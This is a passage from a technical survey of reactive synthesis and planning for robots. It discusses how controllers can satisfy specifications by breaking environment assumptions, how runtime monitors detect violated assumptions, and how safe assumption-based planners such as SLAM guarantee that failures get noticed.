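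The number of symbolic steps grows at the same rate as in the standard algorithm. To compare the two algorithms in practice, Majumdar and colleagues enlarged the maze in both directions and ran both within slugs.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Goals per player | Standard algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
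| 3 × 20 | 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 2 | 94 states, under 1 s | 2,144 states, 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

In all five mazes, the standard algorithm returned a controller that parks the robot where it blocks the obstacle, which takes far fewer states than taking turns. When the obstacle could move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, blocking became impossible. The gap between the standard and new algorithms then narrowed, because much of the standard algorithm's apparent saving had come from not doing the task. In the 3 × 20 maze, the standard algorithm now needed 3,926 states and 37 seconds, and the new one needed 6,000 states and 163 seconds.

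These mazes share one design in which blocking is easy. They show that slugs produces a controller that meets its specification by breaking the assumption when the specification allows it, but not how often ordinary specifications allow it.

Non-conflictingness also presupposes that the environment can use whatever way of meeting the assumption the controller leaves open. Majumdar and colleagues describe an obstacle that must return to the lower left to recharge its battery before it can go to the upper right. Their robot would block the obstacle's path while leaving open a direct route that the obstacle cannot take. The robot would then cause the assumption to fail, because the model leaves out the obstacle's need to recharge.

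### Other ways to require cooperation

Obliging games, which Chatterjee, Horn and Löding introduced in 2010, also require the system to leave the environment a way to meet its objective. As Majumdar and colleagues explain, the system must also achieve its own guarantees whether or not the environment meets that objective. Fewer systems can satisfy this stronger requirement. The two-room robot cannot, because the door may stay shut.

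Cooperative reactive synthesis, which Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer published in 2015, first looks for a strategy that enforces both the assumptions and the guarantees. Here that search fails, because the robot does not control the door and cannot force it to open. The method then looks for a strategy that achieves the guarantees if the environment cooperates in the right way. Majumdar and colleagues fix one such level of cooperation in advance. Obliging games and cooperative synthesis both accept a much wider class of specifications than GR(1), but they make less use of the efficient algorithms that GR(1)'s restricted form allows.

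Ehlers and co-authors applied cooperative synthesis to robot missions in the same year. Conner and colleagues group that work with the non-conflicting algorithm because both leave a continuation in which the assumptions hold. They also mention "kind" controllers, which avoid exploiting badly separated assumptions if any controller can do so.

### How retry rules go wrong

Conner and colleagues (2026) generate specifications from descriptions of robot software, so their specifications give a better idea of how such faults arise in practice. Each description lists capabilities, such as planning a path or grasping an object. The controller activates one capability at a time, and the environment reports at the next step whether it completed or failed. The specification has to deal with retries, because an adversarial environment could report failure every time, and then no controller could guarantee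 finishing the task.

One formulation, which they call Fair-Outcome, adds a liveness assumption for each capability that can fail:

□◇(active → ○completed)

The formula is meant to require that repeated attempts eventually succeed, but it is also true if the capability is inactive infinitely often. In several of the models, the robot must log a failure before trying again, and the capability is inactive during the logging step. The environment can then make every attempt fail without breaking the assumption, so the specification is unrealizable.

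The natural repair uses a memory variable, "pending", which becomes true when the robot activates the capability and stays true until the capability completes:

□◇(pending → ○completed)

This removes the environment's loophole but opens one for the robot. If an attempt fails and the robot never tries again, "pending" stays true forever and no completion can arrive, because the environment may report outcomes only for capabilities that the robot has just activated. Giving up therefore makes the assumption false, as leaning on the door did, and the robot no longer has to reach its goal.

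The alternative, System-Goal, makes no liveness assumption and weakens the guarantee instead. It requires that, infinitely often, either the robot reaches its goal or some capability fails. The robot therefore has to reach the goal if only finitely many attempts fail, but the guarantee also holds if failures recur forever and the robot never gets there.

### Checking the specification and the controller

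Conner and colleagues compared these formulations, with and without the memory variable and under two encodings of the capabilities, in six models:

- a coffee maker whose capabilities never fail, and another whose capabilities can
- a puzzle in which a farmer ferries a wolf, a goat and corn across two rivers
- a simulated robot that delivers butter and bread to a dining table, in one version with no storage doors and in another with a closed fridge and pantry
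- a quadcopter that flies through four gates

Conner and colleagues' software runs Maoz and Ringert's test before synthesis and then audits the finished controller. The audit explores the controller's states one by one, checking first for errors such as an activation without an outcome, two capabilities active at once, or a state with no next step. It then groups the states into sets within which the controller can circulate forever, and reports a set as a trap if no path leads from it to the goal. They prove that, for a controller without dead ends, the audit finds a trap exactly when the controller can enter a state from which it cannot reach the goal. The longest audit took about 75 milliseconds.

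The coffee maker model without failures passed both checks in every configuration. The counts below cover the generated specifications for the other five models. An unrealizable specification yields no controller to audit, and three configurations of the delivery task with doors have no completed run.

| Model | Specifications not well-separated | Controllers with a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee maker with failures | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
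| Two rivers | 4 of 8 | 0 of 6 |
| Delivery, no doors | 8 of 8 | 2 of 6 |
| Delivery, with doors | 5 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Quadcopter | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

All five traps come from Fair-Outcome with the memory variable. In the delivery task without doors, Conner and colleagues repeated the synthesis with 22 different variable orderings for each encoding, and all 44 controllers had a trap. In one of them, which slugs had correctly found to meet its specification, the robot ends up in a three-state loop where it repeatedly activates the capability for putting an item down. It never tries to drive again, so the drive stays pending and the delivery never finishes.

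### Why a failed check does not stop synthesis

A confirmed trap stops the software from building an executable controller. A failed well-separation check only produces a report by default, because it shows that some controller for the specification could win by breaking an assumption, and the one slugs returns may not do so. Users can switch on a stricter setting. Of the 16 specifications in the table that failed the check and still yielded a controller, 11 yielded one that passed the audit.

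Some specifications also fail the well-separation test because of actions that the controller never takes. The delivery specifications assume that the robot never carries two items at once, and the controller's rules forbid it to grasp a second item. The test drops those rules, so in the test the robot grasps two items in succession and the assumption fails. Conner and colleagues rewrote the assumption to constrain the next step instead of the current one, so that the environment must rule out the second item when it chooses its next values. This removed the fault from all seven rewritten specifications, and slugs returned the same controllers as before. Five became well-separated. The other two, which used Fair-Outcome with memory, kept their liveness fault and their traps.

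The check can also be slow. For a hand-written version of the delivery task with doors, it had not finished after 12 hours, although synthesis had taken only about 65 minutes.

Accepting a badly separated specification is still risky, because slugs returns one of many winning strategies, and which one can depend on the order in which the file lists the variables. Another run on the same specification might return a controller that exploits the assumption, so each new controller needs its own audit. Even a clean audit establishes only that a path to the goal always remains. The controller may still loop forever without reaching the goal if the environment never lets it complete such a path.

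Conner and colleagues tried to close the loophole by adding a liveness guarantee that required the robot to keep retrying whatever was pending. For both specifications they tested, slugs returned the same controllers as before, including the one with the trap. The new guarantee was on the right side of the same implication as the others, so the robot no longer had to meet any of them once it had broken the assumption. For the same reason, adding "the robot stops leaning again and again" to the door example would not stop the robot from leaning forever. The safety guarantee "the robot never leans" would stop it, because the robot must keep its safety guarantees even after a liveness assumption has failed.

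They recommend System-Goal without the memory variable, the only formulation that produced executable controllers under both encodings in all six models within their time limits. All the System-Goal controllers they built passed the audit, and two flew on the quadcopter. When the drone lost its position signal in flight, the controller logged the failure and landed it, as the design intended. But the goal in the quadcopter's audit is "finished or failed", so an aborted flight also satisfies it.

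## Which broken assumptions can a monitor detect?

Engineers can check a specification and its controller before the robot moves, but those checks cannot show whether the assumptions are true of the building the robot enters. The robot has to find that out while it runs. *Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs* (De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski, 1998) describes execution monitoring as watching for discrepancies between the actual world and the robot's internal representation of it, and recovering from them. Writing the assumptions down makes it precise what to watch for. A monitor is a program that reads observations during execution and reports whether an assumption has been violated.

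A monitor has only ever seen a finite part of a run that may continue forever. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, work with three verdicts that Bauer and colleagues had introduced. After a finite series of observations, the verdict on a formula is:

- violated, if every way of continuing the run makes the formula false
- satisfied for good, if every way of continuing the run makes it true
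- undecided, if some continuations make it true and others make it false

Bollig (2026) proves in *Runtime Verification* that the first two verdicts are permanent. Each new observation only rules out possible continuations, so if all of them gave the same result before, the remaining ones still do.

### What a finite run can settle

The safety assumption forbids the door from closing while the robot is in the doorway D. If the door does close then, the verdict is "violated", because nothing that happens later can undo it. The verdict can never be "satisfied for good", because the door might still close on the robot at the next crossing.

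A monitor can never decide whether the liveness assumption □◇open holds, because after any reading the door could stay open forever or stay shut forever. Amjad and colleagues make the same argument about the rule that every request is eventually acknowledged, and conclude that no runtime monitor will ever be useful for it.

A monitor can confirm some liveness properties. For example, a single open reading satisfies ◇open, whatever happens later. But liveness assumptions in GR(1) have the form □◇J, which a monitor can neither confirm nor refute unless J is trivial or other assumptions constrain it.

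Researchers call a property monitorable if monitoring it can be useful, but they have defined this in several ways. According to *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023), an early definition covered only safety properties whose violating prefixes meet a technical condition. The weakest definition that Amjad and colleagues discuss requires only that some finite series of observations leads to a permanent verdict. Bollig's stricter definition requires that, whatever the monitor has seen so far, some continuation still leads to a permanent verdict. By this standard □p is monitorable, while □◇p and ◇□p are not.

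Even the stricter definition guarantees little when we apply it to a whole set of assumptions. Suppose we join all the door assumptions into one formula with ∧. This formula is monitorable because, whatever has happened so far, the door could still close on the robot, which would refute the formula. But if the door jams while the robot is waiting in a room, the verdict stays undecided forever. To find out what a monitor can catch, a designer has to consider each assumption separately.

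### The one-step check

A GR(1) safety assumption spans only two neighbouring steps, so a monitor can test it with very little memory. In *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024) define an assumption □ψ as violated exactly when ψ is false for the values of the previous observation, the action the robot took, and the next observation.

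Their software generates the monitor from the specification. At each step, the monitor tests every safety assumption and returns the ones that failed. *INPROVF* (2025), which uses large language models to repair robot controllers, keeps the same definition. An initial assumption needs only one test, on the first reading.

Here is the check for the doorway assumption, □((D ∧ open) → ○open), on a short run of the door example. At each step the robot reads the door and then responds.

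| Step | Door | Robot's response | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | stays in A | nothing to test yet |
| 2 | open | moves to D | holds: the robot was in A |
| 3 | open | moves to B | holds: the robot was in D and the door stayed open |
| 4 | closed | waits in B | holds: the robot was in B |
| 5 | open | moves to D | holds: the robot was in B |
| 6 | closed | is pinned in D | violated: the robot was in D and the door closed |

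At step 6, the previous reading was "open", the robot's action had put it in D, and the new reading is "closed". The left side of the implication is true and the right side is false, so the assumption fails at that step.

Suppose the door closes at step 4, as before, but stays shut while the robot waits in B without leaning on it. By step 1,003 the monitor has read "closed" 1,000 times in a row. Each test compares the same three items: the door was closed, the robot waited in B, and the door is closed again. Neither safety assumption restricts the door in this situation, so both hold every time. The verdict on □◇open is still undecided, and would be even with a longer memory, because the door might open at step 1,004.

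The one-step check can also miss a violation that follows from several assumptions together. Suppose the door has a bolt, and the designer also assumes that a bolted door is closed and stays bolted. If the robot reads "bolted", the door can never open again, so the assumptions can no longer all be true. But the reading is consistent with each safety assumption on its own, so the one-step check raises no alarm. A monitor can catch the problem only by considering how the run could continue.

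### Replacing "again and again" with a deadline

The usual way to make a liveness assumption refutable is to add a time limit. For example, we can replace the assumption that the door is open again and again with the assumption that at every step it is open now or will be within 10 steps. Eleven closed readings in a row refute the new assumption, which would happen at step 14 in the second run above.

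The new assumption is a safety assumption, but GR(1) allows it to refer only to the current and next steps. The robot can get around this by keeping a counter c of consecutive closed readings. The deadline becomes □(c = 10 → ○open), which the one-step check can test. A counter from 0 to 10 takes four extra Boolean variables, so synthesis may have to handle up to 16 times as many states.

A deadline is stronger than the assumption it replaces, so it can be missed while the assumption still holds, which causes a false alarm. If people close the door for an hour every evening and the robot checks it every ten seconds, a 10-step deadline passes within two minutes, even though the robot could get through if it waited the hour. A 400-step deadline avoids this false alarm, but if the door jams, the robot takes more than an hour to detect it.

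If a door is open or closed with equal probability at each step, independently of the past, then with probability one it is open infinitely often, but for any deadline we choose, it eventually stays closed for longer. A 10-step deadline fails after about 4,100 steps on average, and a 20-step deadline after about 4.2 million. A longer deadline therefore makes false alarms rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

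It also matters where the designer puts the deadline. If it is in the specification, the guarantee lapses at the eleventh closed reading, and the controller may have no transition for it even though waiting would have worked. A designer can instead leave □◇open in the specification and use the deadline only in the monitor. When the alarm sounds, someone can go and look at the door, while the robot continues to wait with its guarantee intact. (Another option is to estimate from how often the door has opened before whether it is likely to open again.)

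### When the monitor cannot see everything

The one-step check needs a value for every proposition in the formula, and sensors don't always supply one. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, point out that standard monitors treat a missing proposition as false. Their example is a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. If its log doesn't mention a cut in a barrel, the barrel may be intact, or the camera may have been unable to see the cut. They therefore split each proposition into two, "known to be true" and "known to be false". The door robot needs the same distinction, because if its sensor cuts out while it is in the doorway, a standard monitor treats the door as closed and reports a violation.

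Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, use a model of the system to infer what the sensors don't show. Their monitor keeps a belief state, the set of world states that are consistent with the observations so far. After each new observation it updates this set in three steps:

1. Find every state that the model allows as a successor of a state in the set.
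2. Remove the states that disagree with the new observation. If the sensor reported nothing, this removes nothing.
3. Remove the states from which no run can fulfil the model's liveness conditions.

The third step detects the bolted door if the model includes □◇open. No run from a bolted state can satisfy that formula, so the monitor removes every such state.

To judge a formula, the monitor keeps two of these sets, one for runs that satisfy the formula and one for runs that violate it. The verdict is undecided while both sets contain states. If only the first set contains states, the formula is permanently satisfied, and if only the second does, it is permanently violated. Both of these verdicts assume that the model is right. If both sets are empty, no run of the model fits the observations. The monitor then reports the fourth verdict, "out of model", which means that the system has broken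 the model's assumptions.

We can try this on a door that may jam. In our model, a working door is never closed for more than two readings in a row. The door can jam at any step, and once jammed, it is closed forever. The robot reads only "open" or "closed", so it cannot directly see whether a closed door has jammed. The monitor must judge whether □◇open holds, which the model does not assume.

| Reading | Possible states if □◇open is true | Possible states if □◇open is false | Verdict |
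|---|---|---|---|
| open | working | working | undecided |
| closed | working, closed once | working, closed once; jammed | undecided |
| closed | working, closed twice | working, closed twice; jammed | undecided |
| closed | none | jammed | violated |
| open | none | none | out of model |

The working states appear in both columns because a working door may still jam later. At the third closed reading, a jam is the only remaining explanation, so the monitor reports that □◇open is false. Without the model, it could never have reported this. But the model includes a deadline: it assumes that a working door reopens after at most two closed readings. The last reading shows the door open, which is impossible for a jammed door, so the assumption is wrong in this run and the monitor has to withdraw its verdict.

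The same algorithm can check a set of assumptions without evaluating any other formula. Cimatti and colleagues note that if the formula is "true", the only possible verdicts are "satisfied" and "out of model". The verdict then shows whether the system's behavior still matches its model.

The monitor reports "out of model" only when no run of the model fits the observations, so it cannot detect a broken assumption that leaves no trace in them. Bollig gives examples of small systems in which the observer cannot see an error directly. In one, a visible signal always follows two steps after the error. In another, the signal is certain to come, but the delay can be arbitrarily long. In a third, the observations are the same with and without the error, so no monitor can ever detect it. Sometimes the robot can make a hidden failure visible by acting differently, but choosing those actions is the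 planner's task.

### What a model adds in practice

Cimatti and colleagues tested their method on 55 common LTL specification patterns. For each pattern, they built one monitor that assumed a signal s switches on at most twice and one without that assumption. For eight patterns, only the monitor with the assumption could ever reach a permanent verdict. One of these was "every p is eventually followed by s", which any further p violates once s has switched on and off twice. For 15 patterns, the assumption made some verdicts come earlier. For five of those 15, this happened in more than 50 of 500 random traces.

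The experimenters generated all these traces so that the assumption was true. The results therefore show what a monitor gains from a correct assumption, but not how quickly it detects a false one.

Cimatti and colleagues concede that this assumption may look artificial, so they also modelled a bottling line. A belt carries bottles past three positions. The first adds a red ingredient, the second adds a green one, and every bottle at the third must contain both. A fault that the monitor cannot observe makes the filling fail. In one trace, the fault occurs at state 4. The monitor without a model reports the violation at state 10, when the bad bottle has reached the third position. The monitor with the model reports it at state 6, while the bottle is still at the first, because an ingredient missed there is never added later. The factory could then remove the bottle before wasting green ingredient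 on it. The researchers found this trace by having a model checker search for a run on which the two monitors differ, so it shows that an early warning is possible but not how often it happens.

*Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) extended the method to quantities such as temperature. In its example, a heater warms a tank of water by 10 to 20 degrees per step until the water reaches 100 degrees, and the water cools at the same rate when the heater is off. A permanent fault can switch the heater off. The monitor observes the temperature and the command to switch on, but not the fault.

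The requirement is that whenever the heater receives the command, the water eventually reaches 100 degrees. Suppose the temperature readings are 0, 20 and 10. The water warmed up, so the heater was on. The water then cooled, which in this model means a fault has occurred and the water will never reach 100 degrees. The monitor can therefore report a violation, which it could never do from temperature readings alone.

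When an assumption has a deadline, the monitor can use the model to detect a violation early. If the water must reach 100 degrees within seven steps and is still below 40 after four, it cannot get there in time, because it can gain at most 60 degrees in the remaining three steps. The monitor therefore reports the violation three steps before the deadline.

### In time, too late, or harmless

In the first run of the door example, the monitor detects the closing door as early as possible, but the robot is already standing in the doorway, where it must not be. A faster monitor would not help, because no earlier reading refutes the assumption.

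Meng and Kress-Gazit give an example in which the same one-step check detects a broken assumption in time to stop the robot. The robot has to drive from an assembly area through an aisle to a loading area, and the specification assumes that an obstacle stays in a nearby walkway. The obstacle moves into the aisle while the robot is still in the assembly area. Their software runs the check as soon as the observed state changes, even if the robot hasn't finished its current action, so it can stop the robot before the robot enters the aisle.

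An alarm also doesn't necessarily mean that the goal is in danger. A door that starts closed violates the initial assumption, but the proof never needed that assumption. If the robot leans on a closed door and the door opens anyway, that violates another assumption but makes the robot's task easier. *Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events* (Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit, 2014) presents controllers with recovery transitions, which let a robot continue towards its goals after a violation when possible. Conversely, a door that jams permanently while the robot waits in a room makes the task impossible without ever triggering the one-step check.

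To tell a harmful violation from a harmless one, the robot has to work out what it can still achieve from its current state if the assumptions hold from then on. When the door closes on the robot at step 6, the robot has already broken the rule against standing in a closed doorway. But if the door opens again and no longer closes on the robot, the robot can keep visiting both rooms.

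## How can a planner ensure that a failed assumption will be noticed?

A monitor can only use the readings that the robot's actions produce. If a robot assumes that a parcel is in room A and never looks, no monitor can detect that the parcel is somewhere else. In *Generating Safe Assumption-Based Plans for Partially Observable, Nondeterministic Domains* (2004), Alexandre Albore and Piergiorgio Bertoli therefore make detection a requirement on the plan. They call a plan safe if it succeeds whenever the assumption holds and also lets a suitable monitor detect every assumption failure that endangers its success.

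### Two ways to fetch a parcel

In a constructed example, a robot starts in room A and has to carry a parcel to a depot. The parcel is in A or in B, and all the doors are open. The robot has three kinds of action:

- "Grasp" picks up the parcel if it is in the same room. Otherwise the gripper closes on nothing, and the robot cannot feel the difference.
- "Look" reports whether the parcel is in the same place as the robot, on the floor or in the gripper.
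- "Drive" takes the robot to another place and produces no reading about the parcel.

The robot assumes that the parcel starts in A. The blind plan is to grasp and drive to the depot, and the looking plan is to look first and then do the same. In the table, the two right-hand columns together make up the belief state after each step.

| Plan | After | State if the parcel started in A | State if the parcel started in B |
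|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | start | robot in A, parcel in A | robot in A, parcel in B |
| Blind | grasp | robot in A, holding the parcel | robot in A, parcel in B |
| Blind | drive | robot at the depot, holding the parcel | robot at the depot, parcel in B |
| Looking | start | robot in A, parcel in A | robot in A, parcel in B |
| Looking | look: "parcel" | robot in A, parcel in A | none |
| Looking | grasp, drive | robot at the depot, holding the parcel | none |
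| Looking | look: "no parcel" | none | robot in A, parcel in B |

Both plans reach the goal if the assumption is true. But the blind plan ends in a belief state containing two states, only one of which is a goal state. If the system trusts the assumption and the parcel is still in B, the result is a silent failure, meaning that the system reports success although the execution missed its goal. If the system doesn't trust the assumption, it has to plan again even when the robot is already holding the parcel.

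With the looking plan, the reading "no parcel" rules out every state in which the assumption is true. The monitor reports this before the robot moves, and the planner can start again knowing that the parcel is in B. But if the camera sometimes misses a parcel, "no parcel" leaves both states possible, and the plan is no longer safe.

### Choosing a route that shows mistakes

A plan can also expose a failed assumption without a separate observation. *Using LTL Assumptions to Generate Safe Plans for Partially Known Domains* (Albore and Bertoli, 2005) describes a robot that must travel through nine rooms to a particular kitchen. Its only sensor detects by smell whether it is in a kitchen. The robot's speed is unknown, so a move may carry it one or more rooms in the chosen direction.

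| West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|
| room 3 | room 5 | kitchen 3 (goal) |
| room 2 | wall | room 4 |
| kitchen 1 | room 1 | kitchen 2 |
| start | wall | wall |

No strong plan exists here, so the planner assumes that each move covers exactly one room until the robot reaches the goal. Under this assumption, two routes work, and each takes five moves.

The first route goes north three times and then east twice. After reaching kitchen 1, the robot moves north again. It should now be in room 2, but it may have overshot into room 3, and it can't tell which because neither room smells of cooking. Another move north from room 3 would hit a wall, so a cautious monitor stops the robot after two moves, even if the assumption is true. Albore and Bertoli call this plan "practically useless".

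The other route goes north, east, east, north and north, alternating between kitchens and other rooms. If the robot overshot, it would either smell a kitchen where it expected none or smell none where it expected a kitchen, so the monitor would detect the mistake immediately.

### What the definition requires

Albore and Bertoli's 2005 definition compares traces. A trace records the states, readings and actions of one execution. It fails if the plan calls for an action that is impossible in the current state, or if the plan ends outside the goal. A plan is safe under an assumption if:

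1. every trace on which the assumption could still be true reaches the goal, and
2. every failing trace differs from every successful one in some reading or action, no later than the end of the shorter trace.

*Safe LTL Assumption-Based Planning* (Albore and Bertoli, 2006) words the requirement differently from the 2004 paper. It requires that the monitor be able to tell whether the domain is behaving in one of the ways planned for. Taken literally, this could require a plan to expose harmless failures as well. Suppose the robot also assumes that the corridor lights are on, although nothing in its plan depends on them. The plan can ignore the lights under the 2004 wording, but might have to check them under a literal reading of the 2006 wording.

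The 2005 definition, which comes with almost the same description as the 2006 paper, agrees with the 2004 wording on this point. It requires failing traces to be distinguishable from successful ones, but it doesn't require a success with the lights off to be distinguishable from a success with the lights on. If a safe plan ends without an alarm, the robot has therefore reached its goal, but some assumptions may have been false. The important change since 2004 was that assumptions could be written in LTL, which can describe how the domain develops, as the kitchen robot requires. The earlier work allowed only propositions about the initial state.

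An ordinary assumption-based plan is guaranteed to reach the goal only if the assumption holds. A safe plan guarantees that either the robot reaches the goal or the monitor raises an alarm, whether or not the assumption holds. This is because a failing execution of a safe plan cannot produce the same readings as a successful trace all the way to the end.

The new guarantee still depends on the model, which has to include what can happen when the assumption is false. If room A contains someone else's parcel that looks the same, and the model leaves out this possibility, the robot reads "parcel", delivers the wrong one, and the monitor raises no alarm.

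The definition also doesn't require the robot to detect a failed assumption early. "Grasp, drive to the depot, look" is a safe plan because the final reading distinguishes success from failure. But if the parcel was in B, the robot has made the trip for nothing, and it can't go back for the parcel if the door to the rooms locks behind it.

The definition also limits which assumptions can help. These plans produce only finite traces, and no finite trace can violate □◇open ("the door is open infinitely often"), so any plan that is a solution under □◇open is already a strong plan. A deadline, such as "the door opens within 10 steps", rules out some finite traces and can therefore make a plan possible.

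### Why assumptions make the search cheaper

Without assumptions, a planner with limited sensors has to find a plan that works for every possible initial state, outcome and reading. *Strong Planning under Partial Observability* (Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues, 2006) does this by searching through belief states, which are sets of possible world states. N world states can form up to 2ᴺ − 1 non-empty sets, so the nine rooms of the kitchen example allow 511. If a robot has to collect ten parcels and each may be in A or B, its initial belief state has 1,024 members. Assuming that all ten are in A reduces it to one.

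Some assumptions restrict the future rather than the initial state, so the search has to keep track of what they still require. The 2005 planner, called SLAM, attaches a formula for this to every possible state. The assumption in the kitchen example is

H = ○(δ = 1) U K₃

where δ is the distance covered by the last move and K₃ means that the robot is in kitchen 3. The operator U is read "until": p U q holds if q eventually becomes true and p is true at every step before that. The planner rewrites such a formula as q ∨ (p ∧ ○(p U q)), which separates what must be true now from what must be true at the next step. The search then works as follows:

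1. Pair each initial state with what the assumption requires from there. The kitchen robot has not reached K₃, so its next move must cover one room and H must hold again afterwards.
2. Try each action that is possible in every state of the belief state, and compute where it may lead. Moving north leads to kitchen 1, room 2 or room 3.
3. Drop the states that contradict the assumption. Rooms 2 and 3 are more than one room away, so only kitchen 1 remains.
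4. Split the belief state according to the possible readings. The plan needs a continuation for every reading, but it needs only one action at each point.
5. Abandon any branch that returns to a belief state it has already passed through.
6. When a belief state contains only goal states, mark it as solved and work backwards. An earlier belief state is solved if one action leads to a solved one, or if all the results of an observation are solved.

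The search succeeds once it solves the initial belief state. SLAM stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that represent Boolean functions, so it doesn't have to list every state.

### How the search rejects unsafe plans

The belief state in this search contains only states that fit the assumption, so it cannot show whether a failure would go undetected. SLAM therefore also tracks the set of states the robot may be in if the assumption can still hold, and the set of states it may be in if the assumption has failed or may yet fail. After each action, SLAM removes a state from either set if none of its possible readings could also come from a state in the other set, because the monitor could tell that state apart from all those in the other set.

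SLAM rejects a branch if its next action is impossible in some state of the failure set. At the end of a branch, it accepts the plan only if both sets contain nothing but goal states. Empty sets also pass, because they mean the monitor can detect every failure along the way.

On the kitchen robot's first route, SLAM proceeds like this:

- After the first move north, both sets contain kitchen 1, because the assumption may hold there but may still fail later. SLAM removes rooms 2 and 3 from the failure set, because the missing kitchen smell would reveal the mistake.
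- After the second move, the robot is in room 2 if the assumption has held. The failure set contains rooms 2 and 3, and the readings are the same in both.
- The third move north is impossible in room 3, so SLAM abandons the branch.

SLAM would reject the blind parcel plan at its end, because the failure set contains a state in which the robot is at the depot without the parcel. With the looking plan, both sets become empty as soon as the robot looks.

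### Planning time and replanning

Albore and Bertoli tested SLAM with and without the safety requirement in two domains. They combined SLAM with a monitor that signals a failed assumption when the readings rule out every state that fits the assumption. The system also replanned whenever it could not rule out that the plan was about to fail.

In one domain, a robot crosses a square grid from the south-west corner to the north-east. People stand in unknown cells, and the robot can query proximity sensors before it moves. No strong plan exists, so the planner assumes that the robot never meets anyone. On grids of size 5 to 25, safe planning was faster than unsafe planning because the safety requirement removed parts of the search.

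When the assumption held, safe plans reached the goal without any replanning, while unsafe plans caused endless replanning. Because the unsafe plans did not use the sensors, the monitor could not establish that the next cell was free. It triggered replanning, sometimes before the robot had made any progress, and the new plan did not use the sensors either. The results were similar under the weaker assumption that people always leave the robot at least one free direction towards its goal.

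The other domain is a production chain that refines a raw item in successive phases. Each phase may fail once, which ruins the item until a special operation undoes the phase. An inspection shows whether the item is ruined. Strong plans exist here, but a chain of 20 phases has over a million combinations of failures, and strong planning became very hard for all but short chains. Under the assumption that no phase fails, safe and unsafe planning both handled much longer chains and took similar amounts of time.

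Again, safe plans needed no replanning when the assumption held, and unsafe plans led to endless replanning. Albore and Bertoli then gave the unsafe planner a rule that forced it to begin with an inspection. This prevented the endless loops but not all needless replanning. The system then performed about the same whether or not the assumption was true, so a correct assumption no longer saved any time.

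These results are good evidence that making plans safe adds little planning time in the two domains. The comparison of replanning depends partly on the cautious monitor. If the monitor had treated the assumption as true, the unsafe plans would have reached the goal in the runs where it held, but could have failed unnoticed in the others. The plots also show only computing time, not the time a robot spends on extra readings. The safe plans in the grid use the sensors at every step, which could take longer than the planning on a real robot.

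### Planners that choose their own assumptions

In SLAM, a person has to supply the assumption, and Albore and Bertoli leave extracting it automatically to future work. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, by Davis-Mendelow, Baier and McIlraith (2013), the planner chooses the assumption. For example, a commuter doesn't know whether the subway is running and can't find out before leaving. A plan that works in every case requires walking home. The planner may instead return "walk to the station, take the subway, walk home" together with the assumption that the subway is running when the commuter needs it.

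The user lists which facts the planner may assume. The planner returns a sequence of actions and an assumption for each point along it, where "true" means that nothing is assumed. Every execution that fits the assumptions must reach the goal, and at least one such execution must exist. The second requirement prevents the planner from solving the problem with contradictory assumptions. The planner could still make a merely convenient assumption, such as that the commuter is already at home, if the user allows it. Davis-Mendelow and colleagues therefore also let users state which assumptions they prefer.

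They prove that an assumption about a later step can always be replaced with one about the initial state if the planner may assume any fact. The method works backwards through the plan to compute what must be true at the start for every action to be possible and for the plan to achieve the goal. In the subway example, this gives "the subway is running" as an initial assumption, since no action in the plan affects the trains.

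Their complexity results also show how much assumptions can reduce the memory needed for planning. If the planner is allowed to assume none of the facts that the initial description leaves open, deciding whether a plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If it is allowed to assume all of them, the question is PSPACE-complete, as it is when the initial state is completely known, and polynomial memory is enough.

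However, their definition does not require that anyone be able to detect a false assumption. If their planner is allowed to assume that the parcel is in A, it could return the blind plan. The definition suits the tasks they had in mind, such as presenting a project plan in advance or explaining past events, where the planner has no chance to take readings. People who read the plan can still check the written assumption themselves. Davis-Mendelow and colleagues add that attaching each assumption to the step that needs it makes later monitoring easier.

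Another paper with the same short title, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2018), uses chosen assumptions in discussions between several agents. When an agent doesn't know enough to guarantee a plan, it proposes one that would work under as few extra conditions as possible. The agents then investigate the proposal together.

### Planning a little at a time

A robot can also avoid committing to an assumption by planning only part of the way, acting, and planning again from what it has learned. *Interleaving Execution and Planning for Nondeterministic, Partially Observable Domains* (Bertoli, Cimatti and Traverso, 2004) presents a way to do this that is guaranteed to end, either with the robot achieving its goal or with the system detecting that it can no longer guarantee progress towards it.

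Their 2003 workshop paper, *Interleaving Execution and Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, explains the method. The planner searches belief states as before, but it may return a plan that stops short of the goal. Such a plan must be progressive, meaning that every execution of it passes through at least one belief state the robot has not yet visited. A controller executes the plan and updates the belief state, and the planner starts again from there. Because there are finitely many belief states, the robot eventually reaches the goal or has no new belief states left to visit. The planner reports failure only when no strong plan exists from the current belief state.

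The researchers rejected weak plans, which might reach the goal but might not, because the robot could keep finding such plans and failing forever. The unsafe plans in Albore and Bertoli's experiments caused a similar endless loop. In a maze where the robot could slip, the progressive method solved much harder problems than a planner that had to find the whole plan in advance.

But a plan that leads to new belief states can still take the robot into a dead end. Suppose the door to both rooms locks behind the robot when it enters the depot. The planner could return the blind plan, which is progressive because it leads to belief states that the robot has not visited. At the depot, the robot may or may not be holding the parcel and can no longer go back, so the planner reports failure. A strong plan existed at the start, since the robot could have looked in A and gone to B if necessary. The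 method is certain to reach the goal only in domains where the robot can never enter a dead end.

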